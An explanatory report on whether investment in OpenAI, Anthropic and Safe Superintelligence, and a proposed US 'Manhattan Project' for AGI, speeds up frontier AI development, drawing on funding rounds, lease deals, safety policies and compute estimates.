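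The employees also had money at stake. They held claims on OpenAI's profits, and investors had been about to buy some of these at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Loyalty to Altman and anger at how little the board had explained may have mattered just as much, and it is impossible to tell these motives apart from the letter alone.

The episode shows that a board's legal power to stop a company has little effect if the staff and the main supplier can carry on elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the board never said publicly that it wanted to slow development.

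### The 2025 restructuring

Later investors attached conditions to their money. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. That October, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board, while investors and staff got ordinary shares. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to PPC Land.

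Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI published the new terms between them.

| Subject | Earlier terms | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap |
| Cloud services | Azure only; later, Microsoft had first refusal on new business | OpenAI may buy anywhere, but commits to another $250 billion of Azure services |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | An independent expert panel must confirm it |
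| Microsoft's access to models after AGI | None | Continues until 2032 |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others |

Most of these changes favour speed. Without the cap, very large successes are worth more to investors, so OpenAI can raise more. Without exclusivity, it can rent chips from any company that has them. The change in the last row also allows another rich company to compete at the frontier, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra competitor usually makes everyone less careful.

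One term could slow capability development. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the panel confirms that AGI exists, its models must stay within compute thresholds. But these thresholds are much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of 2025, so they did not limit Microsoft at the time.

The panel also removes an awkward incentive created by the old clause, which let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's licence by declaring AGI on its own. Microsoft will still lose its share of OpenAI's revenue once the panel confirms AGI, according to the Bloomberg report *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*.

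### The funding rounds of 2026

In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, Nairametrics reports. The round had grown to $122 billion when it closed on 31 March, and it valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Amazon and Nvidia were also OpenAI's suppliers. About $3 billion came from individuals through banks, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026).

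The funding round that OpenAI began seeking in September went less well. OpenAI first wanted a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's sources, or $1.5 trillion, according to two investors quoted in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. By mid-November it had raised $15 billion, about half of what it had hoped for, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. These figures all come from unnamed sources.

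Interfax-Ukraine also gives the third-quarter results that OpenAI reported to investors. Revenue rose by about 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, and the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Costs therefore grew by about $4.1 billion while revenue grew by about $3.3 billion, and OpenAI spent roughly $2.10 for each dollar of revenue. The loss and cost figures exclude $2.6 billion in stock-based pay.

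At that rate of loss, $15 billion lasts about four months. This estimate is rough because an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, but it shows why OpenAI has to keep raising money even after the record round in March.

### The Ohio campus

OpenAI's largest commitment is PORTS-Pike, a data centre campus in Pike County, southern Ohio. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years, partly for "frontier training" (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy, a SoftBank company in which OpenAI holds a stake, will build, own and run the site. The campus is partly on private land and partly on Department of Energy land where a uranium enrichment plant used to operate.

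SB Energy has to borrow to build, and its lenders would normally look to the tenant's rent for repayment. OpenAI is a risky tenant because it loses money and lacks a strong credit rating. Nvidia has therefore promised up to $105 billion in support of the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to extend its commitment to the other 3.75. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* sets out how the guarantee works:

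1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy looks for another tenant at the same price.
3. If it finds none, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia pays what is still missing, up to the $105 billion limit.
5. OpenAI then owes Nvidia that money, though an insolvent company may be unable to pay.

Nvidia can also take over the lease. The guarantee covers only finished buildings and ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

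The Next Web stresses that Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes broader support, covering defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as the site's residual value. Under either description, lenders can turn to Nvidia, a very profitable company, if OpenAI fails.

In return, the site will use only Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment in the first phase to contain about 1.5 million of its chips and to bring in $150–200 billion. It had discussed guaranteeing the whole campus, at about $250 billion. Its shares fell 5% after that news came out, and the companies then cut the guarantee to limit Nvidia's risk, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. Nvidia's shareholders can therefore affect how much support OpenAI gets, even though they have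 no say at OpenAI.

The public contribution is mostly non-cash. WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* reports that an Energy Department official said no public dollars were involved. But the Department of Energy (2026) is leasing out the federal land, and $33.3 billion for gas power comes from Japan under a trade agreement with Washington. Pike County (2026) has proposed exempting the buildings from property tax for 15 years in exchange for payments of up to $1.5 billion. Tackett's (2026) *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* reports that the county had not signed a final agreement by 24 November.

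The first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the total, are due in 2028, and construction is scheduled to continue until 2032. The later phases need new power plants and transmission lines, and may also need the support of Ohio's next governor, who campaigned on a conditional moratorium on data centres, as Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant* notes.

The scale would be new. The 1.5 million chips of the first phase will be much faster than H100s, but even at H100 speed they could together perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months, ten times the estimate for Grok 4.

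How much of this capacity counts as acceleration depends on what would happen to the site without the guarantee. Nvidia says that cloud giants can finance such sites themselves, that frontier laboratories often can't, and that it could find another tenant if OpenAI left. This suggests that the guarantee's most certain effect is to move computing power to OpenAI from a richer company. It adds to the world's total only if the site would otherwise have opened later or not at all. Nvidia calls land, power and buildings a critical constraint on new AI data centres. If that is right, the guarantee probably does add some capacity, but Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this claim.

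### Rent, revenue and releases

A long lease turns computing power into a fixed cost. Suppose a developer pays $2 billion a month in rent and expects a new model to add $1 billion a month to its sales. If it holds the model back for three months of testing, it loses $3 billion in sales and still owes $6 billion in rent. A developer that rented chips by the week could rent fewer while it waited.

Fixed rent also makes further training look cheap. The rent is the same whether or not the chips are used, so the cost of another training run is mostly the income they could have earned by serving customers.

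Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to its hardware at about 12 gigawatts, which could grow to 16, and values this business at roughly $600 billion through 2030. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, OpenAI would bring in $200 billion of revenue over five years. To meet its commitments, OpenAI has to increase its sales several times over or have investors cover the difference, and investors are more willing to do that when the company has just released an impressive model.

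However, OpenAI pays for the Ohio site only as finished capacity becomes available, so the rent for that site can't put pressure on it before 2028. OpenAI also paused some training and shelved a planned release over safety concerns in 2026, despite the pressure.

OpenAI's release record doesn't show whether corporate funding sped up its frontier capability. The company took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within about four months. But it had released several strong models under other names between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so counting version numbers exaggerates how much the pace increased. Competition would also produce frequent releases, even at a company without financial obligations to meet.

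### Would the models have come anyway?

The best evidence for acceleration is Google's response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red", according to The New York Times. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. Microsoft had wanted a reaction, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

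OpenAI foresaw the problem too. Its GPT-4 system card, a safety document published with the model in March 2023, says OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the rest of the field. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce this effect, as would publicising the model more quietly. OpenAI had already spent about six months on testing and safety work after training ended, and it launched without the further delay.

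Google, by contrast, didn't need outside funding. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022 and spent about $31 billion on capital projects. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google had published PaLM, a language model trained with about eight times the compute of GPT-3. Google researchers had also invented the Transformer, but the company lacked a reason to hurry language models into products.

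This suggests that Microsoft's money sped up the public release of capable chatbots more than it sped up the underlying capability. But it probably had some effect on capability too. In December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, Google announced Gemini Ultra, its first model that it claimed was better than GPT-4 on most tests. If Google was the closest to matching GPT-4, and if ChatGPT made it work faster, then without OpenAI the same capability would have appeared at least nine months later.

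That estimate assumes nobody else would have paid for GPT-4. In 2019 few investors were offering a billion dollars to a laboratory with no real product, so Microsoft's first investment would have been hard to replace. By 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and other companies would probably have supplied much of what Microsoft did.

Money raised in 2026 is even easier to replace, at least for the industry as a whole. Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for this year exceeds OpenAI's entire March round. If OpenAI had raised half as much, it would have fallen behind, but Google would still be building, and OpenAI's suppliers would have had more chips to sell to others. An extra billion dollars for OpenAI now probably has much less effect on when any developer first reaches a given capability than Microsoft's billion did in 2019. It has a larger effect on whether OpenAI is among the first,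 and therefore on how many companies reach that capability at about the same time.

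## Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence: investor money for labs founded on safety

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and some of their first investors backed them because they feared what AI might do. Microsoft backed OpenAI largely for commercial reasons, so Anthropic is a better test of what happens when people fund frontier development to make it safer. Critics say these investors funded another competitor in a race they wanted to slow. The best-known of these investors responds that someone else would have funded Anthropic if they had not.

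### A careful developer at the frontier

*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) divides the founders' argument into two parts. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful developers build it, so careful developers should stay at the frontier. The second is that rivals will copy a successful developer's safety practices, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

The founders had a scientific reason too. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable models, and a laboratory that works only on small or old models can't study it. On this view, safety research requires frontier models and the large investment needed to build them.

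That leaves open how close to the frontier the company should be. In a 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, Amodei said that Anthropic should build models near the state of the art but shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than others or add to the hype. For a while the company acted on this. It trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and released Claude only in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT.

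In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic proposed building a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The company also predicted that whoever had the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it claimed beat GPT-4 on most common tests. Some early supporters had understood that Anthropic would never push the frontier. Employees have reportedly described the company's earlier restraint as a strategy for that time, not a commitment.

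The evidence for a race to the top is mixed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Dubach points out that regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance. The British government, for example, had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Copying can also lower standards. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, and ten months later Anthropic loosened its own policy.

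### From worried donors to state funds

The table lists some of Anthropic's fundraisings, chosen to show how the kind of investor changed.

| Date | Sum | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Companies of Sam Bankman-Fried (about $500 million) |
| 2023–2024 | Over $10 billion promised | Amazon ($8 billion), Google |
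| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ, with state funds from Singapore and Qatar among others |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC (Singapore's state fund), Coatue, MGX and others |
| November 2026 | About $117 billion after fees | The public and seven technology companies |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both give large sums to research on the dangers of AI. Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was also a prominent donor to such causes. He did not invest in the first round but bought non-voting shares a year later.

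FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In March 2024 its administrators sold about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, and the largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The sale gave a Gulf state a stake in Anthropic, but it could not directly speed up the company's work because the money went to FTX's creditors.

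Anthropic started looking for Gulf money in 2025. That July, WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He admitted that taking the money would probably enrich dictators, which he disliked, but he thought it difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

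He wanted investors who would get a financial return and nothing else, but he recognized that a fund that might invest again later has some soft power even if its contract gives it none. He therefore wanted to find out how much Anthropic could raise without concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them. He still objected to putting large AI data centres in the region because he thought this would give authoritarian governments real power over the technology.

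The memo is unusually direct evidence on acceleration because it records what the head of Anthropic privately believed a source of capital would do for the company's position. But it concerns only Anthropic's own pace, and doesn't show that any capability would have appeared later worldwide without that capital.

Qatar's fund invested that September and MGX followed in February. GIC's total is more than $4.5 billion, according to Bloomberg. No comparable figures are public for the Gulf funds, but Anthropic's prospectus lists only Amazon and Google as significant shareholders, so each fund probably owns less than 5%.

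### What investors can and can't control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The founders thought this duty was too weak on its own. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the law allows directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. The company therefore set up the Trust, which elects most of its board and can remove those directors.

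Large investors have limited formal power over Anthropic. After the listing, Amazon owns 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if it could convert them all, but it chose to keep a contractual cap on its ownership. In November 2024, when Google's stake was already large, Britain's competition regulator concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

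*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

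The listing changed who could overrule the trustees. The founders now hold a majority of the general vote, and employees have a special class of shares with votes on certain matters. Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can override the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. On that reading, outside investors would have less influence than insiders, who also have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists 241 to 245 million shares for each founder, a stake worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial incentive but doesn't remove it, since a larger fortune would also fund more philanthropy.

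Little is known about how the Trust has used its power. Its early choices for the board included Jay Kreps, who ran a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Paul Christiano, the best-known AI safety researcher among the original trustees, left in 2024 to work for the US government. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Anthropic quoted the Trust's chair praising his background in law, governance and international affairs. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. There is no public record of the Trust blocking a model or overruling management, which could mean that it never needed to or that it was unwilling to.

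Funders can apply pressure without votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and missed a target, it could lose capital as well as sales. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $20 billion of Google's conditional funding was still available before the listing, and $10 billion after Google bought shares in the listing.

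Debt works in a similar way. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes can cover rent on Anthropic's chips, with 9% interest added to the loan. If Anthropic borrowed the whole sum at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. These contracts make it expensive for Anthropic to delay releasing a model, though none of them requires a release on a particular date.

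### The end of the pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards, it would pause training until it had better ones. Under that promise, more money from investors could speed up capability only as far as the safeguards allowed.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise. Time reported that, under the new version, the company would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports. Dubach notes that the company said the framework "can and will change".

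Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that it would help nobody if the company stopped training while its competitors carried on. Anthropic's other reasons were that scientists could not yet say clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some safeguards were beyond any single company. Its example of such a safeguard was RAND's SL5, which means protecting model weights against the most capable states. RAND thought this would probably require help from national security agencies.

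That last reason is a good one, because promising to meet a standard that no company can reach alone amounts to promising to stop. Competition is harder to accept as a reason for changing course. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a pledge to pause is useful only when a company would lose something by pausing. After the change, any investor who had relied on the pledge to limit how Anthropic used their money no longer had that limit.

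The change makes Anthropic's pace depend more on its rivals, and so on their funding. It doesn't prove that Anthropic is unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, since the company lost government business over its limits on military use.

### Would the money have come anyway?

Tallinn has publicly defended his investment in Anthropic, saying that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that without him, venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start, perhaps at a better price for it. He also gives more to AI safety as he gets richer. He thinks his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares are likely to do well.

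His money made no difference to the pace only if another investor would have invested a similar sum at about the same time. There is quite good evidence that someone would have done so for the $124 million of 2021. Cohere, another young language-model company, raised $40 million from venture capitalists that September and $125 million the following February. Without its first backers, Anthropic would probably have started some months later at most.

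The $500 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX may have given Anthropic a larger budget for experiments more than half a year early. Two other new AI companies, Adept and Inflection, raised $65 million and $225 million in the spring of 2022. Investors then became more cautious about technology companies, and the next large investment in Anthropic that we know of came from Google around the end of the year. The estimate of more than half a year is roughly an upper limit, because Anthropic could have looked harder for other investors if it had needed them.

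Other investors would also have had to offer the same terms, and Tallinn's own account suggests they wouldn't have. He thinks the founders chose investors like him to keep venture capitalists' appetite for profit from playing a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, other investors might have pressed Anthropic to release Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the early backers may have delayed the public race by a few months. That would be to their credit, but it would also mean that their choice mattered.

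Investors known for worrying about AI gave Anthropic credibility as well as money. Their support signalled to researchers with the same worry that Anthropic was a good place to work, which a venture fund's support could not have done. Tallinn accepts that this may have helped with early recruitment, though he isn't sure. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down a chance to invest, says he mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

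Even if each investor was replaceable, the group might not have been. Suppose each of ten funders reasons correctly that the other nine will fill any gap it leaves. If all ten invest for that reason, the company gets ten investments it would otherwise have lacked. Tallinn concedes that the criticism is fair if we judge the policy followed by everyone in his position rather than one person's choice.

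Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Microsoft had OpenAI as a customer, so Amazon and Google each had a reason to want a strong developer as a customer too, and either might have invested more if the other had dropped out. Without the two companies, Anthropic would have struggled to get the chips for frontier models in 2023 and 2024.

Some defenders argue that investment in Anthropic diverts money from less careful developers. This requires investors to choose between them, and many back both Anthropic and OpenAI. The argument is stronger for chips, because during a shortage rivals can't use the chips in Anthropic's data centres. But chip makers expand production when customers place large orders years ahead, so the diversion is partly temporary.

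Whether Anthropic's existence brought frontier capability forward is a separate question. Its public models were behind GPT-4 until March 2024, so its early funding could have made new capabilities arrive sooner only by pushing rivals to move faster. There is better evidence of this effect from 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, in February, and OpenAI released a comparable tool in April and Google in June. The Epoch AI analyst's account of OpenAI's disappointment with GPT-4.5 also supports it. Rivals had their own reasons to build such tools, so we can't say how much later they would have released them without Anthropic.

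On balance, the replaceability argument is a fairly good defence of Tallinn and Moskovitz's money but a weaker defence of their endorsement. It does little to show that Anthropic's funding as a whole was harmless. In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidising a developer only somewhat more cautious than its rival often reduces safety. Anthropic may fit that description, since its published safety policy resembled those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

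### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, or AI that can outperform experts in nearly all fields. They wrote that this business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. SSI said it would release nothing until it reached its goal, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

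Investors accepted this, and SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in 2025, at $30 billion or slightly above. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested another $5 billion in July 2026. These sums come to about $8 billion, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion, so at least one of the figures is imprecise. Either total is around 3% of what Anthropic has raised.

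SSI has no customers to serve, so it can spend a larger share of its money on research. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever pointed out that larger developers use much of their computing power to serve users and have to employ people to build and sell products. SSI's disadvantage in research is therefore smaller than its total budget suggests. He also thought that progress now depended more on new ideas than on larger training runs. If so, freedom from commercial pressure could make SSI faster at research. That freedom also gives SSI time for safety work but does not oblige it to do any.

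The freedom is not complete either. In 2025 Meta tried to buy SSI and then hired its chief executive, Gross. Nvidia also got more than shares from its deal with SSI. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, but 余 reports that it will now get about ten times as much computing power as it had, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. SSI also gave Nvidia a rare look at its confidential research.

The promise to release nothing may not last either. Sutskever told Patel that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, claimed to have tried the most important new model of the year but didn't name it. SSI appears not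 to have released a model by late November.

机器之心 notes that SSI had published no research in its first two years. Outsiders therefore can't tell how capable its systems are, whether its methods are safer than other developers', or how it divides its computing power between capability and safety. They also don't know what finding would make it stop, or whether anyone could overrule Sutskever. In 2025 JNS relayed reports that job candidates had to leave their phones in a signal-blocking cage before entering the offices. That suggests SSI took theft seriously, but it isn't evidence of how well the company could contain an AI system.

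SSI has probably put less pressure on competitors so far than Anthropic has, because it has released nothing for them to match. But if its research succeeds, governments and other developers may get very little warning.

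## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AI

The funders described so far backed competing companies. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress proposed that the government fund a race to artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some supporters hope that one well-guarded project would be safer than several companies rushing, though it could also move faster than any of them.

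### What the Commission recommended

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on how economic ties with China affect national security. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report's definition of AGI is stricter than OpenAI's because the system must "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Many researchers would call such a system superintelligent.

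The Commission named two specific measures, one of which is authority to sign multiyear contracts. Congress normally approves funding one year at a time. A company with a longer contract can borrow against it and order equipment early, much as Nvidia's guarantee helps SB Energy borrow for the Ohio campus.

The other is a "DX rating" for AI equipment. The Defense Production Act requires suppliers to fill government-rated orders before ordinary ones, and DX is the higher of the two ratings. A chip maker would have to serve the project before its commercial customers, which would redirect chips to the project without increasing the total supply.

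Neither measure covers protecting model weights or testing models, and neither requires the companies to merge. The money would go to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, so Congress could follow the recommendation and end up funding a race between several developers. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper compute for everyone makes a disaster more likely if the difficulty of making AI safe rises fast enough with performance.

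Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a fuller argument for government control five months earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies. He thought that start-ups could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that a comfortable lead over China would leave time for safety work. The Commission also wanted to beat China, but its recommendation does not credit him and lacks the security measures that were a large part of his reason for wanting the government involved.

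In February 2025 two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the AGI proposal with Axios (2025). Much of the Commission's later advice on AI instead concerns China's access to technology. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) recommends tracking technology for advanced chips. It also recommends renting the most powerful exportable chips to Chinese customers instead of selling them, with access only through the cloud, where a supplier can cut them off. The Commission also proposed a national goal of leading in quantum computing by 2030. The public list is incomplete because a recommendation on technology competition with China is in a classified annex.

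The 2026 report, released on 18 November, made 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Under these, exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that their sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit for sensitive uses. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026) reports that Kuiken, by now the vice chair, had said in August that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation.

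The Commission also found in 2026 that China remains well behind in computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. This weakens the case for a crash programme, because a country that is well ahead can be more cautious, and can protect its lead by restricting chip exports as well as by hurrying its own developers.

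### How large a training run could a national project manage?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what such a project could do by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start it, pool the private sector's computing power and spend as large a share of the economy as earlier national projects did. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA received about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo programme, equivalent to $244 billion a year today.

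They used the larger sum, spent every year for three years:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

- 0.8 is the share of the money that buys hardware.
- The first bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before.
- 2.2 × 10¹⁰ is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys with H100 chips.
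- 8,640,000 is the number of seconds in 100 days, the length of the training run.
- 0.4 is the share of their top speed that the chips reach in practice.
- The final 2 reflects that chips run twice as fast with less precise numbers.

The result is about 240 times the estimate for Grok 4.

Berg and Ho made a second estimate by counting chips. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and projected Nvidia's sales forward, which added roughly $230 billion a year. Together, this hardware would equal 27 million H100s, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Under the first formula's assumptions, the result is closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹, which fits their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the difference between the two results amounts to only about four months of growth.

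More importantly, the $230 billion a year is roughly what Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend anyway. The second estimate therefore covers purchases that the private sector would have made without the project, but puts them under one management. It doesn't show how many more chips the country would get if the government added its own money.

A single site for all these chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts normally take about five years to build. Berg and Ho thought a determined government could avoid the delay by using its priority powers to claim gas turbines already on order for 2027, or by diverting electricity from plants near existing data centre sites.

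That now looks optimistic. OpenAI's Ohio campus is about the same size, and even with federal support only a tenth of it is due in 2028. Emergency powers might shorten that schedule, but a project that began today would almost certainly miss the end of 2027.

### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years. They attribute about one of those years to pooling the industry's resources, which would put four to five times as much compute behind the largest project, even without extra power and with the same share of chips going to the largest run. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase equals a little over a year of growth.

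Two years of growth at that rate is a factor of 16. Pooling chips supplies a factor of four or five, so the remaining factor of three or four has to come from extra power and from using a larger share of the chips for one run. The first year's growth needs no new public money, because a government could order companies to share their chips, or the companies could merge.

These are also years of compute growth, which aren't the same as years of capability progress. The earlier estimate was that ten times the compute adds 15 index points. At that rate, pooling would add about 10 points, or eight months of recent progress, and the full 16-fold increase in compute would add about 18 points, or 15 months.

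Even this may be too high for the first years. Berg and Ho warn that a much larger run needs preliminary experiments and trial runs, which take time whatever the budget. Merging the laboratories would also end some independent lines of research. Some of that work is redundant, but a single management might drop a method that a rival would have made work. Merging would also let researchers share discoveries they now keep secret from one another, but Epoch's calculation doesn't include that benefit.

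### What state money would still add

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about three times Berg and Ho's figure for the Apollo program and six times their figure for the Manhattan Project. That is about 2.4% of GDP, using their GDP figure. The comparison is loose because the companies also build abroad and for customers outside frontier AI. Even so, the proposed project no longer looks necessary just to reach the scale of those programs.

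Another $244 billion a year from the government would have less effect now than it would have had in 2019. If chip factories are already full, the money would mostly raise prices and take chips from other buyers. Berg and Ho left these price effects out of their calculation. The Commission's latest recommendation on chip exports rests on the same concern about supply, and treats advanced wafers, memory and packaging as things the country could run short of.

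The state's powers might matter more than its money. It can require suppliers to fill its orders first, open federal land, speed up permits and have intelligence agencies help protect model weights. It can also fund safety research that makes no money.

However, public money could matter a great deal if private investors left. OpenAI raised only about half of what it wanted in autumn 2026, as AI shares fell. In a serious downturn, government contracts could sustain laboratories and chip orders that would otherwise stop, and most of the money would then count as acceleration. Lenders might take larger risks now if they expect such a rescue.

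US policymakers are also considering other uses of public resources. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) discusses having the government own shares in AI companies, which would leave development with those companies. In November 2026, two House committees proposed a national initiative for American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The initiative would do the opposite of a Manhattan Project, because it would help more developers get close to the frontier.

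### The case for a single project

The security argument starts from RAND's view that companies probably need government help to protect their weights from the most capable states. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives this as one reason a government might take control, but she takes no position on whether it should.

A government can help protect a private laboratory without owning it, as it already does with defence contractors. Foreign spies would also need to penetrate only one target if there were a single project. The original Manhattan Project had military guards and strict secrecy, but spies still passed on enough of the bomb's design to help the Soviet Union test a close copy in 1949.

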